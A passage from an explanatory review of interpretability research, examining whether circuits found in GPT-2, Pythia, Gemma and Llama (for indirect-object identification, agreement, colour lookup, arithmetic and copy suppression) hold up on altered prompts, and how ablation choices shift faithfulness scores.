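|---|---|---|
| None | The guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Adjective before the subject | The tall guard near the doctors | 83% |
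| Adjective before the other noun | The guard near the tall doctors | 86% |
| Two adjectives before the other noun | The guard near the respected senior doctors | 88% |
| Opening comment | Apparently, the guard near the doctors | 81% |
| Opening phrase of place | At the office, the guard near the doctors | 85% |
| Adverb before the verb | The guard near the doctors often | 42% |
| Clause about what the subject did | The guard that liked the doctor | 89% |
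| Clause about what somebody did to the subject | The guard that the doctor liked | 80% |
| No second noun (SIMPLE) | The guard | 78% |
| 13 new subject nouns | The lawyer near the doctors | 82% |
| 36 new pairs of verbs | The guard near the doctors (runs or run) | 85% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 82% |

Most of these scores are within a few points of the original, including those for nouns and verbs not used to find the circuit. Yao and colleagues also measured necessity, the share of the agreement gap that disappears when they replace the circuit's activations with averages. Necessity was 78% on the original template, 86% and 76% on the two kinds of clause, 73% on Wikipedia and 67% on SIMPLE.

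The Wikipedia result is less impressive than it sounds because the sentences, though real and with new vocabulary, mostly follow the template on which the researchers found the circuit. Yao and colleagues list all 80 sentences, and every one begins with "The" followed by the subject noun. In nearly all of them a preposition comes next, as in "The walls of the nave" or "The peak of the roof".

#### The adverb and the short sentence

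Adding "often" roughly halves the circuit's effect. The agreement gap falls from 3.70 to 0.56 but stays positive, so the model still prefers the original verb. The circuit no longer accounts for the model's behaviour, even though the model has no trouble with the adverb: its gap before copying is slightly larger than on the original template.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the last word may be specific to predictions made right after a noun phrase. The circuit still scores 80% on another template, where the subject phrase ends in a verb ("The guard that the doctor liked"), so the last word doesn't have to be a noun. These neurons may depend on the subject phrase having just ended, in which case other neurons might be responsible when an adverb follows it. Yao and colleagues propose searching for those neurons but haven't done so.

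A further test copied the circuit's activations between sentences built from different templates. Activations from the three longer templates worked well in SIMPLE sentences such as "The guard", with a sufficiency of 85% to 93%. Activations from SIMPLE sentences reached only 53% to 59% in the longer templates. A list of the circuit's components would not show this difference, because the same neurons and the same head are involved in both directions and only the values they pass on differ. SIMPLE activations may transfer poorly because the subject of "The guard" is also its last word, so the head doesn't have to carry anything from one word to another. The activations may then lack something that longer sentences need.

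#### Why this circuit held up better

The agreement circuit acts at two positions, the subject and the last word before the verb. Every agreement prompt has both, so a researcher always knows where to apply the circuit. The IOI circuit depends on five positions, and adding a second "Mary" to the prompt creates another that the circuit doesn't cover.

Yao and colleagues keep the rest of the model running, so their circuit can't benefit from the removal of a competing signal the way the IOI circuit did. But a high sufficiency shows only that the circuit can change the model's answer, not that it would produce the answer alone, so their 83% shouldn't be compared with a faithfulness of 0.895.

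But the biggest difference may be in the prompts. Nainani and colleagues chose sentences that contradict the explanation they were testing, while most of the changes in the table lengthen the sentence or swap its words, and the verb still depends on the ending of a single subject noun. A fairer counterpart to DoubleIO would be "The guard and the doctor", which needs a plural verb although neither noun is plural. Neurons that respond to plural nouns should fail to detect that this subject is plural. Yao and colleagues' templates include no such subject, so it is unclear whether their circuit would fail on one or whether the model handles it some other way.

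### What a benchmark's held-out data vary

Most researchers will rely on whatever test set comes with a task rather than design their own altered prompts. The most developed example is MIB, a 2025 benchmark from Mueller and colleagues.

The private IOI test set from Mueller and colleagues is more demanding than a change of names. They collected 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places, and divided them all into separate sets for training, validation, public testing and private testing. The private set therefore contains sentence templates, as well as words, that a circuit's discoverers never saw, which makes it a better test than reusing the templates on which the circuit was found.

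The prompt templates are still very similar. In one example, Nick and John have been at a car dealership, and the model has to complete the sentence with the name of the person Nick offered a nail to. The template has slots for two names joined by "and", a place, a third name that repeats one of the first two, and an object, and it ends at "to". The benchmark supplies eight altered versions of each prompt for patching, but these only swap the names or replace them with others, and none adds a mention of the recipient.

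For arithmetic, Mueller and colleagues write each pair of numbers in six formats, from "Q: How much is n1 plus n2? A:" to "n1+n2=". These formats vary more than the IOI frames do, but they describe none reserved for testing. Their synthetic multiple-choice questions all ask for an object's colour and offer four answers, although they have prepared versions with two to ten answers for anyone studying how the mechanism changes.

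These questions also show why researchers need to run the full model on altered prompts before drawing conclusions about a circuit. Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, answered all of the original questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 52% when Mueller and colleagues replaced the answer labels A to D with random letters. A circuit that still answered every question correctly would describe that model poorly. The private IOI set can't reveal this kind of mismatch if the model does as well on its sentences as on the public ones. A circuit could therefore pass that test and still outperform the model on other prompts by as much as Wang and colleagues' circuit does on TripleIO.

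## Studies that trace the circuit again for each prompt

Researchers can find out what a model does when a fixed circuit no longer matches it by tracing a new circuit on each prompt and comparing the results. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) did this for IOI in three models, using 3,000 prompts.

Franco and colleagues used 15 templates that closely match those of Wang and colleagues, with 100 prompts for each template in each name order. None of the prompts adds a second "Mary" or an unusual construction, so any differences between the circuits were already present in the kind of data that Wang and colleagues averaged over to find a single circuit. Franco and colleagues traced only the prompts that the model answered correctly, so their results don't cover its mistakes.

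### How ACC++ traces a circuit

ACC++, a refinement of an earlier method called attention-causal communication, explains why each attention head attends to the words it does. It needs only one run of the model on one prompt, whereas path patching needs an altered prompt and many further runs.

How much a head attends from one word to another depends on a score. Let x be the contents of the residual stream at the word where the head acts, and y the contents at the word it reads from. The head's query and key matrices combine into one matrix, and a standard factorization (the singular value decomposition) turns the score into a sum:

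score = σ₁(x·u₁)(y·v₁) + σ₂(x·u₂)(y·v₂) + …

Each term works as a channel between the two words. The first term is large when x contains a lot of direction u₁ and y contains a lot of the matching direction v₁, and σ₁ sets its weight. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels. Each term splits further according to which component wrote each part of x and y into the residual stream. For a head in layer 9, this gives about 7,500 pieces for each of the two words.

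The tracing then goes as follows:

1. Choose a head and the pair of words it connects, such as Name Mover 9.9 acting at the final "to" and reading from "Mary".
2. Split the stream's contents into pieces, each consisting of what one component wrote in one direction.
3. Rank the pieces by their effect on the head's attention to "Mary". A head's attention weights add up to 1, so a piece ranks highly only if it favours "Mary" over the other words.
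4. Remove pieces from the top of the ranking until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that made the head read from "Mary".
5. Move to the components that wrote those signals, and repeat the procedure for any that are attention heads.

The trace begins with the components that directly affect the right answer's logit and works back towards the start of the model. ACC++ removes signals until a head's attention to a token falls below k/d, where d is the number of tokens the head could read from and k is 2.5 for these prompts. The threshold is therefore 2.5 times what each token would receive if the head spread its attention evenly. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, so when a Name Mover at the last token reads from "Mary", the threshold is 0.18.

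Franco and colleagues chose k from the distribution of attention weights, which bends somewhere between 1.5 and 2.5 times the even share. A lower k produces larger circuits. The researchers acknowledge that the effect of this choice in other settings is unclear.

They weakened and strengthened the signals to check that they matter for the model's answers as well as for attention. This changed IOI performance much more than doing the same to random signals. But a trace mainly shows where heads read. Every connection in it ends at an attention head, except the links to the output. A trace can show that an MLP layer supplied a signal, but not how the layer computed it, and it doesn't cover what a head copies from the word it reads.

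### The distance between two circuits

To compare thousands of circuits, Franco and colleagues treated each one as a set and measured how much the sets overlap. The Jaccard distance between two sets is

distance = 1 − (members in both sets ÷ members in either set)

It is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common.

In an invented example, the circuit for one prompt has three connections: from head 3.0 to 8.6, from 5.5 to 8.6, and from 8.6 to 9.9. The circuit for another prompt has the same three and one more, from 3.0 to 5.5. Head 8.6 also uses a different direction to reach 9.9. The distance between the circuits depends on what counts as a member:

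| Members of the set | In both | In either | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Connections | 3 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Connections with their directions | 2 | 5 | 0.60 |

Franco and colleagues tried all three versions but relied mainly on connections with their directions, because this version separated groups of prompts most clearly. This is sensible for finding groups, but it tends to make any two circuits look very different. The measure also counts each signal as either present or absent, so a signal that barely passes the threshold on one prompt and barely misses it on another affects the result as much as losing the strongest signal in the circuit.

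They then grouped the circuits by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each circuit in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between them.

### IOI circuits in three models

In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clearly separate groups according to whether the prompt named the recipient first (ABBA) or the giver first (BABA), and the wording of the template mattered less.

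Pythia-160M is similar to GPT-2 small in size and design, but its circuits hardly split by name order. They formed smaller groups that mostly followed the prompt's wording. Franco and colleagues examined two of these groups, one in which the two people "were working at" a place and one in which they "were commuting to" it. The circuits were highly similar, with the same heads usually carrying the same signals for different names. One difference came from the extra "to" in "commuting to the station". Head 4.5 detects the repeated name in both groups, but in the commuting prompts it also acts on the repeated "to" and passes a signal on through head 6.5. Franco and colleagues think this helps the model recognize which "to" introduces the recipient. If so, an incidental word can cause a separate group to form without the model using a different method to identify the recipient.

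Gemma-2 2B, which is more than ten times the size of the other models, fits neither pattern. Its ABBA and BABA circuits tend to separate, but the boundary is blurred and several groups mix name orders and wordings. On average, circuits for two prompts from the same template differed about as much as circuits for any two prompts in the dataset. Franco and colleagues suggest that Gemma responds to finer details of the prompt than the two they tracked. Another possible explanation is that ACC++ produces noisier traces in a larger model.

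These differences make it hard to predict which prompts will test a circuit best. Swapping the names is a demanding test for GPT-2 small and an easy one for Pythia-160M, while roughly the reverse is true of rewording the sentence.

### What changes when the names swap places

For each group, Franco and colleagues chose the circuit with the smallest average distance to the rest of the group as its representative. To compare the ABBA and BABA representatives in GPT-2 small, they added up the signals that each head receives in each circuit and computed the cosine similarity of the two totals. The similarity is 1 when the totals point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

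Induction Head 5.9 receives almost the same signals in the ABBA and BABA circuits. Head 3.2 in the BABA circuit and head 4.7 in the ABBA circuit receive closely matching signals at the word where they act, so they may do the same job. Name Mover 9.9 does the same job in both circuits but receives different signals. The similarity between the two circuits' signals is negative at the final "to" and close to zero at the words the head could read from.

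The BABA representative comes from the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and S-Inhibition Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to". Head 9.9 reads from "Kelly" because the two signals match. In the ABBA representative, "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the right answer is the first item, so marking the second item would fail. Heads 0.9, 0.11 and 1.9 instead supply more general information about the role of "Justin" in the sentence's structure, and head 8.6 writes a matching signal. The two circuits also have much in common. For example, the same five MLP layers mark the recipient's name as a proper noun in both.

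If the two names in the prompt about Jack and Kelly swapped places, head 9.9 could still be described as copying the recipient's name. A researcher who studied only the original prompt might reasonably conclude instead that the head attends to the second item in a pair. That description would fail after the swap, which is about the smallest change one can make to an IOI prompt.

The comparison has its own weaknesses. It explains only two prompts, each representing a group of up to 1,500. Each prompt has connections typical of its group, but the explanation of those connections may not hold for the rest of the group. The two prompts also come from different templates, so some of the differences between them could be due to wording. Tracing the same sentence with its names swapped would have been a cleaner test.

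The descriptions of the signals are also uncertain. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote them after reading passages in which each signal was strong. For the signal about the second item in a pair, the passages that Franco and colleagues print are mostly code and formulas, such as lines where a variable y follows a variable x. The description therefore has some independent support, since it doesn't come from IOI sentences. But the procedure favours signals that attract a head to a word, and Franco and colleagues warn that it may miss signals that suppress the alternatives. Wang and colleagues thought suppression was the main function of the S-Inhibition Heads, so this account of head 8.6 may be incomplete.

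In a larger automated test, one language model wrote descriptions of thousands of signals and a second model judged whether each description fitted. The description fitted passages where the signal was strong reliably better than it fitted random passages for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Explanations built from these descriptions are therefore least reliable in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models.

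### Why pooling the two name orders hides the difference

Haklay and colleagues had to separate the two name orders because their method, position-aware edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of each connection separately at each position in the prompt. The method covers the connections through which a head moves information from one word to another, which earlier automatic methods left out. It estimates each effect by multiplying the change in a component's output between two prompts by the sensitivity of the final answer to that output. This is much faster than patching every connection in turn.

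Prompts vary in length, so researchers can't add up the scores at, say, the fifth token of each one. Haklay and colleagues instead divide every prompt into a list of labelled spans, called a schema. One span might be the recipient's name, and another the phrase that describes where the two people went. Information in a language model flows only from earlier words to later ones, so the spans have to come in the same order in every prompt. ABBA and BABA prompts put the names in different orders, so Haklay and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each.

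A single schema could have covered both orders by putting the two names in one span, but this would have mixed signals from the recipient's name with signals from the giver's. Suppose a head always reads from the first name in the sentence. It would help on ABBA prompts, where that name is the right answer, and might do as much harm on BABA prompts. Its average effect across the pooled prompts would then be close to zero, even though it affects every prompt.

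Cancellation between positions within a prompt is also substantial. Haklay and colleagues ranked connections for IOI in GPT-2 small with and without this cancellation, and the two lists of the top 1% differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% for lists made by one method from different parts of the data. In GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, position-aware circuits for ABBA prompts predicted the same next token as the full model with far fewer connections than circuits that ignored position.

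The schema would have required Haklay and colleagues to trace two circuits even if the model used one mechanism, so their two circuits don't show that it uses two. The evidence for two mechanisms comes from ACC++, and the split is clean only in GPT-2 small. In Pythia-160M, tracing one circuit for each name order would separate prompts with similar circuits while still pooling wordings whose circuits differ.

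The right way to divide up a prompt may also vary between models. In Llama-3-8B, circuits from schemas written by a language model were slightly more faithful than those from a schema people designed for GPT-2 small. Haklay and colleagues suggest that the human schema may not suit the larger model, and advise against reusing schemas across models.

### The same task in four languages

Franco and colleagues also wrote 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, using four templates and both name orders in each language. They traced these in Gemma-2 2B and in mGPT, a model trained on many languages, with k lowered to 1.5.

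Most of the same heads and MLP layers took part in every language, but the signals between them were often specific to a language. When the comparison included directions, the circuits grouped by language. In mGPT they also grouped by name order, which again had no clear effect in Gemma. Comparing components alone would suggest that the English circuit carries over to French almost unchanged.

However, the model may still solve the task the same way in each language, even with language-specific signals. The words are different, so a signal that starts from "and" may point in a different direction from one that starts from "et" even if it serves the same function. The grammar also varies. For example, the Spanish prompts contain an extra pronoun (the "le" in "le dio una bebida a"), which gives the heads another word to read from.

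According to the abstract of *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, the later version of this work, the distances between circuits in different languages are consistent with how closely the languages are related. This is weak evidence, because four languages make only six pairs, three that include English and three between Romance languages. Any measure that set English apart from the rest would therefore look fairly consistent with relatedness.

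### Whether IOI has a single circuit

The two versions of the paper make different claims about IOI. In the February 2026 abstract, Franco and colleagues wrote that "there is no single circuit for IOI in any model", and that different templates produce systematically different mechanisms. The abstract on the website of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, no longer includes that sentence. It reports that the circuits form well-defined clusters, and that heads receive systematically different signals in different clusters.

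The data support the later claim better. Whether a task has a single circuit depends on how much two circuits can differ before they count as separate. If a circuit includes the direction of every signal, almost any two prompts will have slightly different circuits, partly because of where the threshold falls. The claim that no single circuit exists would then be true of nearly every task, and so uninformative. The clusters are more informative, since an arbitrary threshold is unlikely to produce differences that correlate with name order or wording.

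Even the later claim is too strong for Gemma-2 2B, because its clusters are not well defined. The evidence that the clusters correspond to different ways of finding the recipient comes mainly from the two representative prompts in GPT-2 small. In Pythia-160M, the two groups that Franco and colleagues examined seem to share most of their mechanism.

These results are compatible with those of Nainani and colleagues, who found all 26 heads of the original circuit at work on their altered prompts, because the two studies measured different things. The same heads can take part on every prompt while receiving different information, as Name Mover 9.9 does when the names swap places.

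The two studies also compared different sets of heads. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads don't include 3.2 and 4.7, which seem to substitute for each other when the name order changes, or the three early heads that supply information about "Justin". A comparison limited to those 26 can't detect changes in these other heads.

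## The same components on other tasks and on ordinary text

After researchers assign a role to a component on one task, they can check whether the description still fits on other tasks and ordinary text. For example, a head described as copying names in IOI sentences might copy names everywhere, which would support the description. It might also copy colours and places, which would make name copying a special case of a broader role. Or it might only have appeared to copy names on the prompts the researchers examined, which would make the description wrong. A description that is too narrow is a smaller problem than a wrong one, since it is still true of the original task.

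### From names to colours

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares IOI with a task called Colored Objects. Each prompt starts with a solved example, showing that the answer should be a colour. The prompt might then list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask what colour the pencil is. GPT-2 small did poorly on this task, so Merullo et al. used the larger GPT-2 medium, after confirming that its IOI circuit contains the same main classes of head.

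They traced both circuits by path patching and kept the top 2% of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads that were in at least one circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. The heads that detected a repeated word were largely the same in both circuits, as were the heads that copied the answer.

The circuits differ in how they use the repetition. In an IOI sentence, the repeated name is the wrong answer, and inhibition heads reduce the mover heads' attention to it. In Colored Objects, the repeated word "pencil" leads to the right answer, and three other heads, which Merullo and colleagues call content gatherers, pass the mover heads information about which object the question is about. The circuits therefore detect repeats on both tasks, but mark the repeated word as one to avoid only in IOI.

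The Name Movers copy colours as well as names, so moving names is a special case of what they do. Even "copying" may be too narrow a description, because on prompts such as "The capital of France is", four of the shared mover heads attended to "France" and raised the score for "Paris". Early MLP layers had built up information at the word "France", and the heads seem to have moved some of it to the end of the prompt.

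#### Repairing the second circuit

GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example, so they didn't help the model choose. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced these heads to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. They did the same with head 19.1, a negative mover head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to.

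| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

These figures don't show that the model could do the task by itself, because the researchers had to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The improvement from the negative mover head is unsurprising, because that head directly lowers the scores of the wrong colours.

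The mover heads' response is better evidence. They attended less to the wrong colours, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled on average. This is as expected from the IOI circuit, so the inhibition heads can steer the mover heads on a task that has nothing to do with names. But the inhibition heads don't normally help GPT-2 medium on Colored Objects. Replacing their output with its value from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%.

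#### How typical the overlap is

Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects partly because its solution looked similar to that of IOI, so the 78% overlap is probably near the high end. They also traced a circuit for the greater-than task, and only 3 of its 18 components (17%) were in the IOI circuit. Those 3 are about 7% of all the components in either circuit, which is the fairer figure to compare with 78%.

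The overlap also shrank in larger models. A preliminary analysis compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task's answer. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still behaved as mover or negative mover heads on Colored Objects, so a head can keep its role on a new task where it matters much less.

### Shared components and shared function

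Li and Subramani argue that researchers studying reuse often treat shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm without checking whether every task needs those components. In their study, component-level circuits overlapped even between addition and ARC, a set of science questions, and only neuron-level circuits were task-specific.

This objection is weaker against Merullo and colleagues, who examined what the shared heads did and found few of them in the greater-than circuit. But IOI and Colored Objects both end with the model copying a word from the prompt, so some of the overlap may come from that final step. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) has a similar problem. It found that heads selected on symbolic prompts also affected answers to prompts in ordinary language. Both kinds of prompt required a yes or no, so the heads may have been shared because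 they help produce that answer, not because they process the evidence in the same way.

A more direct test is to run one task's circuit on another task. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) did this for nine tasks in GPT-2 small in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. For each task, they took the smallest circuit they found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, ran it on the other tasks, and divided its score on each by the score of that task's own circuit. A value of 1 means the two circuits did equally well.

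Two of the tasks were naming a category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems") and naming a country from its capital ("Tirana, the capital of" should lead to "Albania"). Their circuits had an overlap of 0.58, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit scored only 0.2 on categories. Two variants of the greater-than task had a similar overlap, 0.64, and their circuits worked well in both directions.

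Two circuits can differ in how faithful each is on the other's task, even though their overlap is the same in both directions. If one circuit has 20 components and another consists of 10 of those 20, their overlap is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. The larger circuit might do well on the smaller one's task because it contains all of the smaller one's components, but the smaller circuit lacks half of the larger one's. Hanna and colleagues' category circuit was much larger than the others, and it was moderately faithful on subject-verb agreement and on a test of gender bias, neither of which requires naming a category. A good score on another task may therefore result only from a circuit's size.

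Across all pairs of tasks, component overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86, but Hanna and colleagues advise against using one to predict the other. The correlation is high because circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical circuits succeed, but it doesn't help predict results for the pairs in between. It also matters which parts overlap, because some, such as the connection from the input to the first MLP layer, are often crucial.

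Moderate overlap is common even within a task. Rai and colleagues compared the top 5% of connections in circuits for different versions of the same task and found an average overlap of 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and what they varied. Researchers therefore often can't infer much about shared function from the overlap. Running the circuits on each other's tasks helps, but it tests each circuit as a whole, so researchers still have to examine what the individual components do.

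### A head that lowers the right answer

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is one of the two Negative Name Movers in the IOI circuit, which lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues suggested that such heads might keep the model from being too confident. It was hard to tell from IOI sentences alone why a model would learn to do this.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the same head on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of the data on which GPT-2 was trained. They concluded that its main role is to stop the model from repeating earlier words too readily. For example, a model reading "All's fair in love and" may expect "love" again:

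1. Earlier components predict "love", which has already appeared in the text.
2. Head 10.7 detects this prediction and attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the score for "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

On an IOI sentence, the Name Movers predict "Mary", and head 10.7 suppresses that prediction because "Mary" has already appeared. This hurts the model here because "Mary" is correct, but the head improves predictions on ordinary text overall. Wang and colleagues described the head's behaviour on IOI accurately, but it is a special case of a broader role, which is to suppress predicted tokens that appeared earlier in the text. This role also explains why the head lowers the score of the token that would continue a repeated sequence of random tokens.

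#### Testing the role across ordinary text

Some of the evidence comes from the head's weights, which don't depend on any prompt. McDougall and colleagues calculated how the head would change the model's output scores if it attended to each token in GPT-2's vocabulary. For 85% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most. They also calculated that, for 96% of tokens, the head would attend most strongly to an earlier copy of the token if the model were predicting it.

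They then tested how much of the head's effect on real text this role explains. They removed everything the head does except copy suppression, leaving it able to read only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most expected to come next, and only to lower the score of the token it read from. For comparison, they replaced the head's direct effect on the output with its average. In both cases they measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

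effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept ÷ divergence with the head's effect averaged out)

The result was 76.9%, rising to 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where the head matters most. This supports a general role much more strongly than a result on a few templates would, because the test covers the kind of text the model was trained on.

McDougall and colleagues don't explain when the head suppresses a word or how strongly, and about 23% of its effect remains unexplained. Some of the remainder could be a separate function. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites earlier work on a head in a four-layer transformer that served several functions depending on context. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) suggests that heads may not have fixed roles, because what a head does depends on which others are active.

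The negative heads' broader role also improves the explanation of IOI. The Backup Name Movers only partly explain why the model copes so well without the Name Movers. Ablating the Name Movers also weakens the prediction of "Mary", which gives the negative heads less to suppress. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the Name Movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads.

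It isn't clear how far this extends to other models. McDougall and colleagues found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 medium and weaker ones in the Pythia models, but didn't work out the mechanism there. Heads that share a label may also have different effects. On IOI sentences, the negative mover head that Merullo and colleagues identified in GPT-2 medium attends to the repeated name and lowers its score, which helps the model, whereas head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the score of the right answer.

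### Published labels that fit poorly

A published label can also fit a component poorly even when no broader role has been found for it. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues described head 2.6 in the IOI circuit of Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, meaning that it attends from each token to the one before. Haklay and colleagues had built an agent to explain circuits, and it didn't consistently find this pattern. They then checked the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

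With 150 examples, the 42% figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the true figure is probably below or close to half. That is too low for a head whose main role is supposed to be attending to the previous token everywhere. But the head may still have something to do with previous tokens, since a head that chose at random among dozens of earlier tokens would pick the previous one far less often. Haklay and colleagues don't report the same figure for other heads, so it's unclear whether 42% is unusually high.

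Researchers could reply that they meant a component's label to describe only its role in the task they studied. This is a reasonable defence of the label for head 2.6. In the IOI circuit, a previous-token head only needs to attend to the preceding word at one position, right after the first "John", and head 2.6 might do that reliably whatever it does on the Pile. Haklay and colleagues themselves ask their agent to describe each component's role in the task, not its general role.

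But the name "previous-token head" describes a behaviour without mentioning a task, so readers can easily take it as general. Limiting every role to its own task would also make circuits much less useful. Merullo and colleagues point out that if a model handled every task in its own way, a circuit for each task would be no more useful to researchers than the full model.

#### Value fetcher heads

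The same defence doesn't work when a label fits poorly on the task researchers introduced it for. Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking in LLaMA-7B with prompts that list which object is in which box and end with something like "Box F contains the". They labelled 40 heads as value fetchers, meaning that the heads attend to the object in the right box and copy it to the output.

Haklay and colleagues examined all 40 heads on 500 examples of this task. They measured how often each head attended most to the correct object, and how often its output, translated directly into token scores, gave the highest score to a wrong object from the prompt. They also replaced each head's output with the same head's output on another prompt and counted how often this raised the probability of the right answer by at least 1%. A real value fetcher should score high on the first measure and low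 on the other two.

| Head | Attends most to the correct object | Output favours a wrong object | Replacing the output helps the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.3 | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| 24.5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |

Only 12 of the 40 heads attend most to the correct object in more than half of the examples, and five attend most to a wrong object more than half the time. Head 18.3 fits the description well, but head 24.5 usually attends most to a wrong object, and head 14.13 rarely attends most to the right one.

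The description may still be true of the group. The heads' outputs add up in the residual stream, so 40 heads could retrieve the right object together even if many of them were unreliable alone. Replacing a head's output helped the right answer in at most 18% of examples, so none of them regularly worked against it. But for many of the heads alone, the description is wrong or at least seriously incomplete. This problem was already present in the original prompts, so finding it didn't require testing the heads on other tasks.

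### Neurons that respond to certain numbers

A component's role can also fail to hold when only the numbers in a prompt change. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In their main example, Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They based this score on the right answer's logit relative to the highest logit, so it isn't directly comparable with the IOI figures.

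Despite the score of 0.96, the individual neurons in the MLP layers are evidence against one general procedure for arithmetic. For each operator, about 45% of the important neurons were not important for any other operator. Many neurons were also active only for certain numbers. Neuron 12439 in layer 24, for instance, responds to subtraction problems whose answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when one of the operands falls within a certain range.

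Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. Each neuron applies a simple rule that narrows down the answer a little. For "226 − 68 =", several of these rules slightly raise the score of 158, and together they make it the model's answer. The researchers classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator as following at least one recognizable rule. The criterion was fairly loose, since a neuron counted if the prompts that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule predicted.

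Whether a role holds on new numbers therefore depends on the size of the part it describes. The later MLP layers promote the answer across these prompts. But a researcher who studied only "226 − 68 =" might call neuron 12439 a subtraction neuron, even though it is largely inactive on "900 − 68 =". Measuring faithfulness couldn't reveal this mistake, because Nikankin and colleagues' circuit includes whole MLP layers and so keeps the neurons for every range of numbers.

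They also used only problems that the model solved correctly, each with two whole numbers written in digits. Each number and each answer was short enough to be a single token. The results don't show whether the same neurons contribute when the numbers are written as words or appear in a longer question.

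## Tests of whether the scores and circuits are stable

A circuit's faithfulness score depends partly on how researchers ablate the rest of the model, and the circuit itself depends on the prompts and settings they used to find it. Any of these can make a circuit look more or less general than it is. If a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9 on its original prompts and 0.6 on new ones, researchers can't conclude from the drop alone that the model works differently on the new prompts.

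### One circuit with many scores

Miller and colleagues rescored published circuits while changing details of the method that are easy to overlook. They describe an ablation experiment by six choices:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate whole components or single connections
- what to put in place of the original values
- whether to treat token positions separately
- whether to remove information or restore it
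- whether to act on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Their main example is the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads, treated token positions separately and used average values as replacements, which gave the score of 87%. Changing these details moved the score:

| Change to the method | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
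|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% when positions are separate |
| Use values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though the difference is only clear for whole heads |
| Stop treating token positions separately | Lower |
| Calculate the average values from more prompts | Higher |
| Average the ratios for each prompt instead of dividing the averages | Much higher |

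Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The first row matters most because Wang and colleagues specified which heads pass information to which, so ablating connections tests their claim most closely. On that test, the circuit typically favours the right name more strongly than GPT-2 small does, even though the original score was 87%.

The last row follows from arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5 ÷ 2.5, or 100%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

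Scores also vary widely between prompts when the method stays the same. For the IOI circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit also scored consistently higher on BABA prompts, which name the giver first, than on ABBA prompts. A new test set with more BABA prompts would therefore raise the score even if the circuit generalized no better.

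Two scores are comparable only if researchers calculated them in the same way on prompts with a similar mix of name orders. Even then, mean ablation causes a difficulty because it replaces a head's output with its average over a set of prompts. A researcher who moves to new templates must choose whether to average over the old templates or the new ones, and the choice changes the replacement values.

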